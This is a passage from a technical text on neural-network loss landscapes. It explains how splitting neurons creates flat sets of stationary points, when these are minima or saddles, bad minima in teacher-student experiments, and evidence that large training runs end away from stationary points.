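
Both are zero when every error is zero. They can also be zero when the errors are large, because another factor is zero or because the terms of the sum cancel.

### Zero, dead and identical neurons

**Zero weights.** If σ(0) = 0, as for tanh, both formulas give zero when every weight is zero, whatever the data. The same false candidate appeared at the origin in the two-weight model and the small tanh network of earlier sections. Adding a bias to the output only moves the point to where the bias equals the average correct output, because the gradient for that bias is the sum of the errors. The weights are still zero there, so the network predicts the average for every input.

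**Dead neurons.** A ReLU neuron has output 0 and slope 0 wherever w·x is negative. With training inputs 1 and 2, a neuron with any negative w is off on both, so its gradients are zero, and these points fill a region. In the first hidden layer, where the inputs are the fixed training data, plain gradient descent never switches such a neuron on again. If the inputs are 1 and −1, no weight alone turns the neuron off on both, but a large negative bias does.

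**Identical neurons.** If two neurons have the same input weights and the same output weight, they get the same gradients and stay identical after each step. For example, let two tanh neurons both start at v = w = 0.5, with one example, x = 1 and y = 1, and a learning rate of 0.1. After one step both have v = 0.525 and w = 0.521. Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, point out that the whole run then stays inside the parameter space of a smaller network. A hundred identical neurons can compute no more than one. Random starting weights avoid this, since two neurons then start out identical with probability zero.

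### Reordering the neurons

The output is a sum over neurons, so their order doesn't matter. Swapping two neurons, with all their weights, gives a different point in parameter space with the same function and the same loss. A solution with m distinct neurons therefore has m! copies. Tanh networks have more, because tanh is odd and changing the signs of both v and w leaves a neuron's contribution unchanged. With ten neurons, reordering gives 3,628,800 copies and sign changes multiply that by 1,024, for about 3.7 billion. *Local Minima and Plateaus in Hierarchical Structures of Multilayer Perceptrons* (Fukumizu and Amari, 1999) cites a proof that, for tanh, reorderings, sign changes and their combinations are the only analytic maps of the parameters that preserve the function at every setting.

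A copy of a global minimum is just as good as the original, but these copies show that the loss is not convex in general. In a two-neuron network, halfway between a global minimum and its copy with the neurons swapped, both neurons have the same weights, so a single neuron could compute the same function. If the loss were convex, this midpoint would also be a global minimum, which is impossible when two neurons fit the data better than one.

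### Splitting a neuron

A much larger family of stationary points comes from narrower networks. Take any stationary point of a network, and pick a hidden neuron with input weights w and output weight v. Replace it with several copies, all with input weights w, and give copy j the output weight λⱼv. The shares λⱼ must add up to 1, but each can be negative or larger than 1.

The copies together contribute Σλⱼvσ(w·x) = vσ(w·x), exactly what the original neuron did. The output is unchanged for every input, so every error rₖ is unchanged as well, and so are the gradients for all the other neurons. For copy j,

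∂L/∂vⱼ = Σₖ rₖσ(w·xₖ),

∂L/∂wⱼ = λⱼv Σₖ rₖσ′(w·xₖ)xₖ.

A neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weights v can be split into k copies that keep w and have outgoing weights λⱼv, where the shares λⱼ sum to 1. The gradient for copy j's outgoing weights is the old gradient for v, and the gradient for its incoming weights is λⱼ times the old gradient for w. If the original network was at a stationary point, both old gradients were zero, so the wider network is at a stationary point too, whatever the shares. If v isn't zero, splitting one neuron into two therefore turns a single stationary point into a line of them, and splitting it into k copies gives a flat set of dimension k − 1, all at the same loss. Conversely, if the split point is stationary, so was the original.

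For example, suppose a one-neuron model with activation e^z computes v·e^(wx), and the inputs −1, 0 and 1 have correct outputs 0, 3 and 0. At v = 1 and w = 0 the model outputs 1 for every input, so the errors are 1, −2 and 1. The gradient for v is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, and the gradient for w is −1 + 0 + 1 = 0. The Hessian has eigenvalues 3 and 4, so this is a strict local minimum, with a loss (half the sum of squared errors) of 3.

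If we split the neuron in two, the output becomes λe^(w₁x) + (1 − λ)e^(w₂x). At w₁ = w₂ = 0, every value of λ gives a stationary point with loss 3.

For λ between 0 and 1, both output weights are positive and stay positive under small parameter changes. A sum of exponentials with positive weights is convex in x, so its value at 0 is at most the average of its values at −1 and 1. Among outputs with this property, 1, 1, 1 is the closest to the targets 0, 3, 0. The loss therefore can't drop below 3 nearby, and all these points are local minima.

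For λ = 2 the output weights are 2 and −1. Moving w₁ to −0.1 and w₂ to −0.2 changes the outputs to 0.989, 1 and 0.991 and lowers the loss to 2.980, so this point is a saddle.

The local minima are bad. The loss is 1.62 when the output weights are 3.84 and −1.92 and the input weights are 0.693 and 1.386. But a path of constant loss leads out of these minima, because changing λ from ½ to 2 doesn't change the network's function.

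### From Fukumizu and Amari to the embedding principle

When Fukumizu and Amari wrote their 2000 paper, researchers widely believed that these networks had local minima, but nobody had a general proof. Even for XOR, a four-example task that needs a hidden layer, the suspected minima had turned out to lie at infinite weights. Fukumizu and Amari split one neuron in two and proved that the best solution of the smaller network can become a segment of local minima in the larger one, with saddles on the rest of the line, as in the worked case. They proposed that this explains plateaus, the long stretches of training in which the loss hardly falls. With training on one example at a time, the weights would wander randomly along the segment until they reached the saddles.

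Their proofs cover one hidden layer. In *Avoiding local minima in multilayer network optimization by incremental training* (2021), De Santis, Liuzzi and colleagues extend the constructions to deep networks. Besides duplicating neurons, they add neurons with zero output weights and neurons with zero input weights. Neurons with zero input weights output a constant, which the biases of the next layer cancel. De Santis and colleagues note that the number of resulting stationary sets grows exponentially with the size of the network.

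A theorem by Simsek and colleagues, which Maleknia and Sato quote, describes these sets for networks with one hidden layer. If a network with r neurons is at a stationary point and can't be reduced to a smaller network, that point produces separate flat sets of dimension m − r in a network with m neurons. There is one flat set for each way of assigning the m neurons to the r originals that leaves no original out. One such stationary point with two neurons therefore produces 2¹⁰ − 2 = 1,022 flat sets of dimension 8 in a ten-neuron network.

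*Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) named the general result the embedding principle, which says that the loss of a fully connected network contains all stationary points of all narrower networks of the same depth. A stationary point of a network with K fewer neurons becomes a K-dimensional flat set, as long as no layer of the narrow network has only zero weights. The principle holds for any data and any differentiable loss, and Zhang and colleagues expect it to hold for convolutional networks too if whole channels are split.

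They also looked for these points in real runs. A ReLU network with 400 hidden neurons, trained on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, reached a stage where its loss hardly fell. Apart from some with very small weights, its neurons formed 58 groups with nearly parallel input weights. Merging each group into one neuron and training briefly gave a 58-neuron network that stalled at the same loss and agreed with the original on about 98.5% of 10,000 test images. The original run was only near a stationary point, but the match suggests that this point was inherited from a much narrower network.

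The longer version, *Embedding Principle* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022), showed that the inherited sets can have more dimensions than neuron splitting alone suggests. If two neighbouring hidden layers each gain ten neurons, splitting gives 20 dimensions, while the paper's rough estimate is 20 + 10·10 = 120. The paper also proved that the numbers of positive, zero and negative Hessian eigenvalues never fall when a stationary point is embedded in a wider network this way, so a point with a direction of negative curvature still has one in the wider network.

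### Which split points are minima

Ding, Li and Sun (2026), in *A Geometric Characterization of the Stationary Plateau for Two-Layer Neural Networks*, worked out which points on these sets are minima and which are saddles, for one hidden layer, a smooth activation and squared error. Their main tool is the inner Hessian of the split neuron,

H = v Σₖ rₖσ″(w·xₖ)xₖxₖᵀ,

which for squared error is the matrix that Fukumizu and Amari had used for two copies.

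To see where it comes from, suppose that the original point is a local minimum with nonzero loss, and let copy j change its input weights by dⱼ. If all the copies make the same change, the narrow network could have made it too, so it can't lower the loss. The new possibility is that the copies move apart while their weighted average, Σλⱼdⱼ, stays at zero. Their first-order effects on the output then cancel, and the loss changes by approximately

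½ Σⱼ λⱼ dⱼᵀHdⱼ.

In the worked case, H = 2. Substituting w₁ = (1 − λ)ε and w₂ = −λε into the formula gives λ(1 − λ)ε², which is positive exactly when λ is between 0 and 1.

| Inner Hessian or neuron | Shares that give a local minimum | Shares that give a saddle |
|---|---|---|
| All eigenvalues positive | all shares positive | all others |
| All eigenvalues negative | one share positive, the rest negative | all others |
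| Eigenvalues of both signs | none | all |
| Nonzero, but some eigenvalues zero and the rest of one sign | depends on the case | at least those that fit neither of the first two patterns |
| Zero, but the neuron is locally effective | depends on the case | at least some |
| The neuron's output is constant nearby | all | none |

A negative inner Hessian reverses the pattern of the worked case. If the correct outputs there are changed to 1.5, 0 and 1.5, the point v = 1, w = 0 is still a strict local minimum of the one-neuron network, but H is now −1. Splitting the neuron equally gives a saddle, because the copies can move in opposite directions and bend the output into a valley, which fits the data better. Shares of 2 and −1 give a local minimum.

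The fourth row matters more for wider networks. With two copies, only the shares (1, 0) and (0, 1) fit neither pattern. With three copies, a whole region of shares fits neither, including (2, 2, −3).

A neuron is locally effective if arbitrarily small changes to its input weights can make Σrₖσ(w·xₖ) nonzero. If one copy of such a neuron gets share 0, its output weight is zero, so its input weights can change slightly without changing the loss. Some arbitrarily small change makes the gradient for that output weight nonzero, and a small step in the output weight then lowers the loss. The original point is therefore a saddle.

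The last row describes dead ReLU neurons. Ding and colleagues assume a smooth activation, but their proof of this case uses only the fact that small changes to the weights don't affect the neuron's output on the training data. Copies of a dead neuron are also dead, and none of them can lower the loss.

Their classification leaves a small gap for neurons that are neither locally effective nor constant nearby. For example, suppose the inputs 1 and −1 both have correct output 1, and the network uses tanh without biases. Its output is then an odd function of the input, and at the best fit, 0, both errors are −1. The sum −tanh(w) − tanh(−w) is zero for every w, so no neuron is effective, although each neuron's output varies with w. In this case all the split points are global minima, because no odd function fits better.

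If the original point is a saddle, some small change to the narrow network lowers the loss. The wide network computes the same function as the changed narrow network, and so has the same lower loss, if the input weights of every copy move by the same amount and the change in the output weight is divided according to the shares. This works for any shares, so every point on the flat set is also a saddle.

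A network trained with squared-error loss can have a local maximum only where the loss is constant nearby. The output is linear in the output weights, so the loss is an upward-opening parabola in each output weight unless the neuron it multiplies outputs zero on every training example. Changing a weight in at least one direction along such a parabola raises the loss, so a local maximum requires all neurons to output zero on all the data. Ding and colleagues show that the neurons must also still output zero after any small change to the weights. This happens, for example, when every ReLU neuron is dead, and such a point is also a local minimum. Ding and colleagues extend the argument to any depth and any convex loss function. Every stationary point outside these constant regions is a local minimum or a saddle.

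The classification explains part of an experiment by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues. They trained a two-neuron tanh network to a point where all Hessian eigenvalues were positive, then split a neuron into equal shares to get three and then four neurons. The number of negative eigenvalues went from 0 to 1 to 2. Equal shares are all positive, so splitting can add negative eigenvalues only if the inner Hessian has a negative eigenvalue.

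### Stationary points that don't depend on the data

Whenever a narrow network is at a stationary point for a dataset, its split versions are stationary for that dataset too. Zhang, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Uncovering Critical Sets of Deep Neural Networks via Sample-Independent Critical Lifting*, asked whether this holds for every stationary point of a wide network that computes the same function as the narrow one. They call such a point sample-independent if it is stationary for every dataset that makes the narrow point stationary, and sample-dependent otherwise.

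Adding an unused neuron, with output weight 0 and arbitrary input weight u, doesn't change the function, but it may not produce a stationary point. The gradient for the new output weight is Σrₖσ(u·xₖ), which need not be zero. In the worked case this gradient is e^u + e^(−u) − 2, which is zero only at u = 0, where the new neuron is a copy of the old one with share 0 of its output weight.

With a fourth example, the sum can also be zero at another value of u. Let the inputs be −1, 0, 1 and 2, with correct outputs 3, −4, 5 and 0. At v = 1 and w = 0 the errors are −2, 5, −4 and 1, and the one-neuron network is again at a stationary point. The network with the unused neuron is also at a stationary point if u = ln 2 ≈ 0.693, because −2·½ + 5·1 − 4·2 + 1·4 = 0. This stationary point depends on the sample, since the same setting isn't stationary for the first dataset.

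The 2025 paper proves that, for one hidden layer with m neurons and inputs of dimension d, such points exist once there are more than 1 + (d + 1)m examples. In the worked case the threshold is 3, so 4 examples are enough. For any given dataset with nonzero loss, the suitable input weights for the unused neurons form a set of measure zero, and all the resulting points are saddles.

Deep networks also have sample-independent stationary points that the known splitting and embedding operations do not produce. In a network with three hidden layers and tanh activation, setting all the weights into the first two layers to zero makes the output 0 for every input and the gradient zero for any dataset, whatever the weights of the third hidden layer and the output layer. Collecting more data therefore can't remove these points. A neuron added to the third layer can have any weights and the point stays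 stationary, whereas the embedding operations tie the new neuron's weights to the existing ones.

### What a singular Hessian leaves undecided

The Hessian has a zero eigenvalue for each direction along a flat set, as it does on the curve ab = 1 in the two-weight model, so it is singular at every point of the set. Fukumizu and Amari note that the usual sufficient test for a minimum therefore can't apply to their split points.

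In the worked case with correct outputs 0, 3 and 0, the eigenvalues after the split depend on λ:

| Output weights | Hessian eigenvalues | Type |
|---|---|---|
| ½ and ½ | 0, 1, 2, 6 | local minimum |
| 1 and 0 | 0, 0, 4, 6 | saddle |
| 2 and −1 | −1.2, 0, 6, 13.2 | saddle |

When the output weights are 2 and −1, the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, so the point is a saddle. When the two weights are equal, the point is a minimum, but the sufficient test can't show this because the Hessian has a zero eigenvalue. The version of the test for sets of minima, which Rebjock and Boumal studied, does show that the point is a minimum, because the only zero eigenvalue is in the direction of the line of stationary points.

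Neither the necessary nor the sufficient second-order test settles whether the point with output weights 1 and 0 is a local minimum. It passes the necessary test because no Hessian eigenvalue is negative, but it has a second zero eigenvalue that doesn't come from the line of stationary points. The corresponding direction changes the unused neuron's input weight, which has no effect on the loss while that neuron's output weight is zero. Combining this with a small change in the output weights lowers the loss, for example to 2.9989 at v₁ = 1.1, v₂ = −0.1, w₁ = −0.01 and w₂ = −0.11. The drop is proportional to the change in v₂ times the square of the change in w₂, a third-order effect that the Hessian doesn't capture.

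Having more parameters than data also produces zero eigenvalues. Adding data can remove these, but not the zeros that come from splitting. To classify split points, Fukumizu and Amari, as well as Ding and colleagues, therefore had to compare losses directly, matching each nearby parameter setting of the wide network with a setting of the narrow one.

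## Bad local minima and whether training reaches them

Copying and splitting neurons gives a neural network huge sets of stationary points, many with a high loss, but training usually reaches a low loss. This may be because nearly all the bad stationary points are saddles, which gradient descent tends to leave, or because bad local minima exist but training rarely ends at them. Theorems support the first explanation for some kinds of network, but training reliably gets stuck on some small problems.

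### Networks without bad local minima

Baldi and Hornik proved in *Neural Networks and Principal Component Analysis* (1989) that a linear network with one hidden layer, trained on squared error, has no bad local minima. Kawaguchi's 2016 theorem extends this to any depth, with conditions only on the data. The inputs must vary in every direction, there must be no more outputs than inputs, the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs must have full rank, and a matrix built from these correlations must have distinct eigenvalues.

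The proof is short when every layer has one unit. The network then multiplies its input by p, the product of all its weights, and the loss is a convex function g(p). The gradient for each weight is g′(p) times the product of the other weights. At a stationary point where p does not minimize g, g′(p) is not zero, so the product of the other weights must be zero for every weight. This requires at least two zero weights. Giving the zero weights tiny values makes p slightly positive or negative, depending on the signs we choose, and the loss falls for one sign of p and rises for the other, so the point is a saddle.

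However deep it is, a linear network computes only a linear function, so these theorems cover a problem that simpler methods already solve. (A later section gives a test for whether a particular stationary point of a deep linear network is globally optimal.)

Many of the guarantees for networks with activation functions rely on width and on the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality. Liu, Zhu and Belkin showed that the inequality holds near the random starting point of a wide network, but proving convergence also requires showing that training stays in that neighbourhood. Suppose the lowest loss is zero and the inequality holds with constant μ. In the limit of small steps, the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², so √L falls at the rate ‖∇L‖²/(2√L), which is at least √(μ/2)·‖∇L‖ by the inequality. Integrating over the run shows that the parameters travel a total distance of at most √(2L₀/μ), where L₀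 is the starting loss. If the inequality holds throughout a ball of that radius around the start, the path can't leave the ball, and the loss goes to zero.

In the two-weight model, with loss ½(ab − 1)², this argument works whenever |ab − 1| ≤ (a² + b²)/4 at the start. The start (2, 0.2) qualifies because 0.6 is less than 1.01. The start (0.1, 0.1) doesn't, because 0.99 is more than 0.005, although gradient descent from there also reaches a global minimum. A wide network can meet the condition more easily because many weights contribute to μ, so each has to move only a little. Relying on width is also the weakness of the approach, because such results typically need a width that grows as a high power of the number of examples, and networks in this regime behave almost like linear models (Wang, 2026, *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*).

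### A small excluded set can still attract training

Wang's theorem requires only one wide layer and covers many architectures, including a common type of transformer. Wang proves that every stationary point outside a set of measure zero is a global minimum with zero loss. A set of measure zero, such as a line in a plane, is one that a random draw hits with probability zero.

The argument uses a matrix J whose rows are the gradients of the network's outputs, one row for each output on each example. With squared error, the gradient of the loss is Jᵀr/N, where r is the vector of errors and N is the number of examples. If the rows of J are linearly independent at a stationary point, Jᵀr is zero only when r is zero, so the network fits every example exactly. The rows are dependent only where the determinant of JJᵀ, the tangent kernel from earlier, is zero. This determinant is an analytic function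 of the parameters, meaning that it equals a power series near every point, so unless it is zero everywhere, it is zero only on a set of measure zero.

The theorem assumes squared error, inputs from a continuous distribution, and an analytic activation such as tanh or GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU). ReLU is not analytic, so the theorem does not cover it. The wide layer can be the last feedforward block of a transformer, but it needs more than N·d hidden units, where d is the number of outputs. The 124-million-parameter language model from the first section processed about 47 million passages. If they were all distinct, this layer would need more than 47 million units, even counting each passage as one example with a single output.

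Wang states that the theorem describes the landscape, and that gradient descent may still approach stationary points in the excluded set from outside it. A small example, outside the class of networks in the theorem, shows how. If all three layers of the three-weight model share a single weight w, the loss is ½(w³ − 1)². The global minimum is at w = 1, and the only other stationary point is w = 0, where the loss is ½. From w = −1, with a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent moves to −0.4, −0.349, −0.311 and so on towards 0. With small enough steps, every negative start leads to 0, so half of all starts lead to an excluded set of measure zero.

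Wang also proves that full-batch gradient descent brings the gradient below a chosen tolerance from almost every starting point, under conditions on the learning rate and the landscape near a stationary point. Each step reduces the loss by at least a fraction that depends on the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ at that step. In the shared-weight example, this eigenvalue is 9w⁴, which shrinks so quickly as w approaches 0 that even infinitely many such reductions don't bring the loss to zero.

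### Bad minima in a teacher-student problem

One way to test for bad minima is to train a network on data it can fit. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) generated the correct outputs with a "teacher" network, the sum of k ReLU neurons with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1. They then trained a "student" of the same form with n neurons, which can copy the teacher and reach a loss of zero if n is at least k. The inputs followed a normal distribution, and the loss was the exact average over that distribution, so a finite sample couldn't be the cause of any bad minima.

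For each size, the table shows what percentage of 1,000 gradient descent runs, each from a random start, ended at a bad local minimum.

| Teacher neurons k | Student with k neurons | Student with k + 1 | Student with k + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | 0% |
| 18 | 90.0% | 36.9% | 0% |

At k = 20, 94% of the runs with an equal-sized student failed. Students with two or more extra neurons never failed, but the experiments stopped at 20 student neurons. The failure rate with one extra neuron was rising, so it is hard to predict what would happen at larger sizes.

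These end points really are local minima. A computer finds only points with a tiny gradient, so Safran and Shamir proved that a true minimum lies nearby. If the gradient at a point has length at most ε, the smallest curvature is λ, and third derivatives are at most B, then the loss at distance t is at least

F − εt + ½λt² − Bt³/6,

where F is the loss at the point. When ε is tiny, there is a small distance r at which this exceeds F in every direction. The lowest point inside the ball of radius r is then a local minimum. For k = 6, this places a minimum with a loss of about 0.025 within 0.0000002 of the computed point, and rigorous arithmetic rules out rounding errors.

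At that minimum, five of the six student neurons each nearly match a different teacher neuron, and the sixth points away from the remaining teacher neuron. The other five tilt slightly towards that teacher neuron, which makes up for some of the missing output. For k = 20, the average loss at the bad minima was 0.033, while always predicting the average output would give about 3.4. The solutions where these runs got stuck therefore still explain about 99% of the variation in the outputs.

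One extra neuron can help so much because it can turn a bad minimum into a saddle. Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, proved that splitting a suitable neuron in two does this if the lengths of the student's weight vectors at the minimum add up to at most k. They then trained from at least 500 starts for each size from 6 to 100. Every minimum they found met the condition, and splitting any one of its neurons produced a saddle. The theorem doesn't exclude new minima that appear only in the larger network, and the table shows that some do.

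Although extra neurons can make a global minimum easier to find, they can also slow convergence to it. With n = k, the loss is strongly convex near each global minimum. With n > k, Safran and colleagues proved that the PL inequality fails arbitrarily close to every global minimum at which no neuron is zero. Suppose two student neurons each equal half of a teacher neuron, and one moves by a small vector εu and the other by −εu, where u is perpendicular to the teacher neuron. The errors are then proportional to ε and occur only near the teacher neuron's kink, on a fraction of inputs proportional to ε. The loss is therefore proportional to ε³, but the squared gradient norm is at most proportional to ε⁴, so no fixed μ satisfies the inequality as ε shrinks.

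### Three data points that stop a network of any width

Adding neurons doesn't always help. Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early Alignment in Two-Layer Networks Training is a Two-Edged Sword*, trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer, with biases, on three examples:

| Input | Correct output | Best straight line |
|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 1.1 | 0.690 |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.674 |
| 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.636 |

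Two neurons can fit the three examples perfectly, for example with 4·max(−0.475 − x, 0) + 1.28·max(x + 0.5, 0). Boursier and Flammarion used 200,000 neurons with very small initial weights and ran gradient descent for two million steps. The network ended up computing the best straight-line fit, with half the mean squared error at 0.088 instead of zero.

**Alignment.** At the start, the weights are so small that the network outputs almost zero everywhere. A neuron's input weights (including its bias) therefore change at a rate proportional to its output weight times the sum of yₖ·(xₖ, 1) over the examples on which it is active. If the output weight is positive, this turns the neuron towards the average of yₖ·(xₖ, 1) over all three examples, which is (−0.258, 0.667). A neuron pointing that way is active on all three examples. Neurons turn much faster than they grow, so nearly all those with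 positive output weights point the same way before any of them is large enough to affect the output much. The exceptions are neurons that are inactive on all three examples, which never move.

The aligned neurons then grow together. Since they are active on all three examples, their combined output on those examples is a straight line in x, and gradient descent finds the line that fits them best.

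**Getting stuck.** The least-squares line is too low at the two outer examples and too high at the middle one. A small neuron with a positive output weight, active only at the first example, would lower the loss, but no such neuron is left. Neurons with negative output weights remain, but they can't help. One that is active at only one outer example would lower an output that is already too low. The other cases follow from the fact that the errors of a least-squares line sum to zero when weighted by any linear function of x. A neuron active at all three examples is linear across them, so it would not change the loss to first order. A neuron active at the middle example and one outer example has the same effect as a linear function plus a decrease in the output at the other outer example, so it would raise the loss.

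The matrix J from Wang's proof illustrates the same point. Each neuron is either active on all three examples or inactive on all of them, so its contributions to J are linear functions of x. These functions span only two dimensions, but three examples require three dimensions.

Boursier and Flammarion proved that this happens for a whole region of similar three-point data sets, in the limit of small steps. The data set in the table lies outside the region covered by the proof but behaves the same way. The initial weights must be below a threshold that depends on the data but not on the number of neurons, so the failure persists in the limit of infinite width. This is compatible with a theorem of Chizat and Bach (2018), who proved under certain conditions that infinitely wide networks reach a global minimum if training converges. Their proof requires neurons pointing in every direction throughout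 training. Smooth activations preserve this property, but with ReLU and finitely many examples, alignment can destroy it.

The theorem also assumes that, at the start of training, each neuron's output weight is at least as large as the length of its input weights, which stops the output weight from changing sign. Without this assumption, some output weights change sign early on, and the network fits the three points. But in a second experiment, also without it, a network trained on 40 examples from an eight-neuron teacher ended up equivalent to one with five neurons.

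Larger initial weights avoid this problem, but they move training towards the almost-linear regime of the wide-network theorems, where the trained network can predict poorly on new data. Boursier and Flammarion suspect that solutions like the straight line may still predict well, even though they fit the training data poorly.

### Saddles and random starting points

Jason Lee, Max Simchowitz and colleagues proved in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) that gradient descent from a random start has zero probability of converging to any given saddle with a direction of negative curvature. The loss must be twice continuously differentiable, and the learning rate must be below 1/β, with β as in Sun's theorem. Panageas and Piliouras extended the result to continuous sets of saddles, the case that matters for neural networks.

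Near a stationary point, one step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the point along each Hessian eigenvector by about 1 − ηh, where h is the eigenvalue and η the learning rate. If h is negative, this factor exceeds 1 and the distance grows. To converge to the saddle, a run must land on a surface of measure zero where the growing part is exactly zero. The condition on the learning rate makes each step reversible, so the starting points that eventually lead to this surface also form a set of measure zero.

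In the two-weight model, the saddle at the origin has eigenvalue −1 in the direction (1, 1) and eigenvalue 1 in the direction (1, −1). With a learning rate of 0.1, each gradient descent step near the origin multiplies the components in these directions by about 1.1 and 0.9, respectively. From (0.1, −0.1), gradient descent moves straight to the origin. From (0.1, −0.0999), the sum of the two weights starts at 0.0001 and grows by about 10% per step, so gradient descent escapes after about 100 steps. Starting ten times closer to the line where the weights sum to zero adds about 24 steps. Gradient descent can therefore spend a long time near a saddle that it eventually escapes.

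In linear networks with one hidden layer, every stationary point that isn't a global minimum has a direction of negative curvature. The theorem therefore implies that a run that converges almost surely ends at a global minimum, provided that β is finite along its path.

For the three-weight model, the proof does not apply at the origin. Every eigenvalue of the Hessian there is zero, so every factor is 1, and growth or decay depends on higher-order terms. In the limit of small steps, a² − b² and b² − c² stay constant during training, so a run can converge to the origin only if all three weights start with the same absolute value, and such a run does so if their product is negative. From (−0.1, −0.1, −0.1) with a learning rate of 0.1, the weights are still at about −0.009 after 1,000 steps. From (−0.1, −0.1, −0.09), training escapes after about 600 steps. Random starts avoid the origin in this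 model, but when the three layers share a weight, half of all starts converge to it.

The theorem doesn't apply to the other failures in this section either. Safran and Shamir's bad minima have positive curvature in every direction. Boursier and Flammarion's loss has kinks, and training can stop at a saddle or a local minimum, depending on the initial weights. It stops at a local minimum if each output weight starts strictly larger than the length of its neuron's input weight vector.

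### Where large training runs end

All of this assumes that training ends at a stationary point. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*. They trained ResNet101, an image network, on ImageNet for 90 passes through the data, using the standard schedule of dividing the learning rate by ten every 30 passes. Within each 30-pass stage, the loss settled but the length of the gradient stayed roughly constant.

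Sampling noise makes the gradient from a small batch of examples longer than the gradient of the full training loss. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated the length on larger and larger samples, up to about 164,000 images. The estimated length fell from 2.68 to 2.04, 1.55, 1.16, 0.96, 0.82, 0.76, 0.72, 0.71 and finally 0.70. If the true length is 0.70, the excess in the squared length should halve each time the sample doubles, and it roughly does, going from 6.7 to 3.7, 1.9, 0.9 and 0.4. Noise therefore accounts for most of the first estimate but almost none of the last.

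They also ruled out some simpler explanations. With a constant learning rate of 0.01, the gradient still didn't shrink in a run of 300 passes through the data. Smaller learning rates led to larger gradients. A Transformer-XL language model trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, showed the same behaviour even more clearly. On CIFAR-10, however, the gradient went to zero.

CIFAR-10 is different because the network fits its training data almost perfectly. The logistic penalty log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is positive when the prediction is correct, has a slope in z of size 1/(1 + e^z), which is never larger than the penalty. If the loss goes to zero and the weights stay bounded, the gradient must therefore go to zero too, but this guarantee doesn't apply to a model that can't fit its data.

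How can the loss settle while the gradient stays large? Averaged over random batches, one step changes the loss by about

−η‖∇L‖² + ½η²hG²,

where h is the curvature along the step and G² is the average squared length of a batch gradient. The first term is the progress from moving downhill, and the second is the loss from overshooting. When the two cancel, the loss stops falling even though ‖∇L‖ isn't zero. The parameters keep moving, much as gradient descent on |x| kept jumping between −0.05 and 0.05. If h and G were fixed, a smaller learning rate would lead to a smaller gradient, but in the ImageNet runs both the curvature and the noise rose as the learning rate fell. Zhang and colleagues derive a relation of this kind and describe their argument as heuristic.

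Measurements on later models support the same conclusion, but less directly. In *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, Defazio (2025) trained a 120-million-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, and the gradient norm more than doubled towards the end. Defazio attributes this rise to the way weight decay acts on normalised layers as the learning rate falls, and a corrected form of weight decay largely removed it. For an image network trained on ImageNet, the correction removed the jump at the end but not a slow rise throughout training.

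But these are batch gradients, and a batch gradient can be large at an exact minimum. Suppose a model predicts a single number w for two examples with correct outputs 0 and 2. At w = 1 the full gradient is zero, but the gradient for each example has size 1. Defazio likewise argues that noisy labels keep batch gradients from vanishing even near a minimum. The rising curve therefore shows that a small batch gradient isn't a usable sign that training has finished, but we can't tell from it how far the run ended from a stationary point.

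*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports gradient lengths on held-out text for the Pythia language models of 89.4 at 70 million parameters, 20.2 at 1 billion and 21.7 at 2.8 billion. Even a minimum of the training loss would generally have a nonzero gradient on such text, so these numbers are weak evidence about where training ended.

Researchers can now run a direct test on a larger model. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, released a 1.6-billion-parameter language model with its complete pretraining data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Researchers can estimate the gradient of the training loss at those checkpoints on increasingly large samples, as Zhang and colleagues did for ImageNet.

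### Theory that assumes a vanishing gradient

When a model fits its training data almost perfectly, it is often reasonable to treat the end of training as approximately a stationary point. The evidence is against this for large language models and for image networks trained on ImageNet, so theorems about stationary points may not describe those models.

Some theory assumes that training approaches stationary points. *Stability as a Liability* (2026), which analyses the training of language models, assumes that the weights stay bounded and that the gradient goes to zero, then proves that the points around which training accumulates are stationary. The proof is correct, but the conclusion follows almost immediately from the assumptions because the gradient is continuous. If the gradient norm in a real run levels off at 0.70, neither the result nor anything derived from it applies to that run.

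A local minimum must have zero gradient, and a flat loss curve doesn't guarantee that. Zhang and colleagues prove that once the average loss has stopped changing, a small enough cut in the learning rate makes the next step lower the loss on average, unless training has settled on stationary points. This fits the common practice of cutting the learning rate when progress stalls.

They propose replacing the stationary end point with a stable distribution of weights, in which individual weights keep moving. For networks trained with weight decay from sufficiently small initial weights, they prove that the average change in the loss per step goes to zero, without assuming that the gradient does. The theorem doesn't require a smooth loss or a perfect fit to the data. However, it doesn't determine how low the loss gets, or even guarantee that the average loss approaches a fixed value.

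## Classifiers that converge to a KKT point without the largest margin

When a network labels every training example correctly, its weights often grow for as long as training runs, as w does under the one-weight loss log(1 + e^(−w)) from an earlier section. For a large class of networks, the direction in which the weights grow is a KKT point of the problem of maximizing the margin, but the margin there need not be the largest, even among nearby directions.

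### The margin problem

Let f(x; θ) be a network's output for input x, and let its sign be the predicted label, +1 or −1. For an example with correct label y, y·f(x; θ) is positive if the prediction is right. The margin is the smallest value of y·f(x; θ) over the training set.

A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its parameters by any c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. ReLU networks without biases or skip connections (links that carry a layer's input past the layer) are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers. If a two-layer network of this kind has a positive margin, doubling its weights quadruples every y·f(x; θ) and lowers the loss on every example. The loss is positive for all finite weights, so it can approach zero only if the weights grow without bound. Scaling the weights by a positive constant doesn't change the predicted labels, which depend only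 on the direction of θ.

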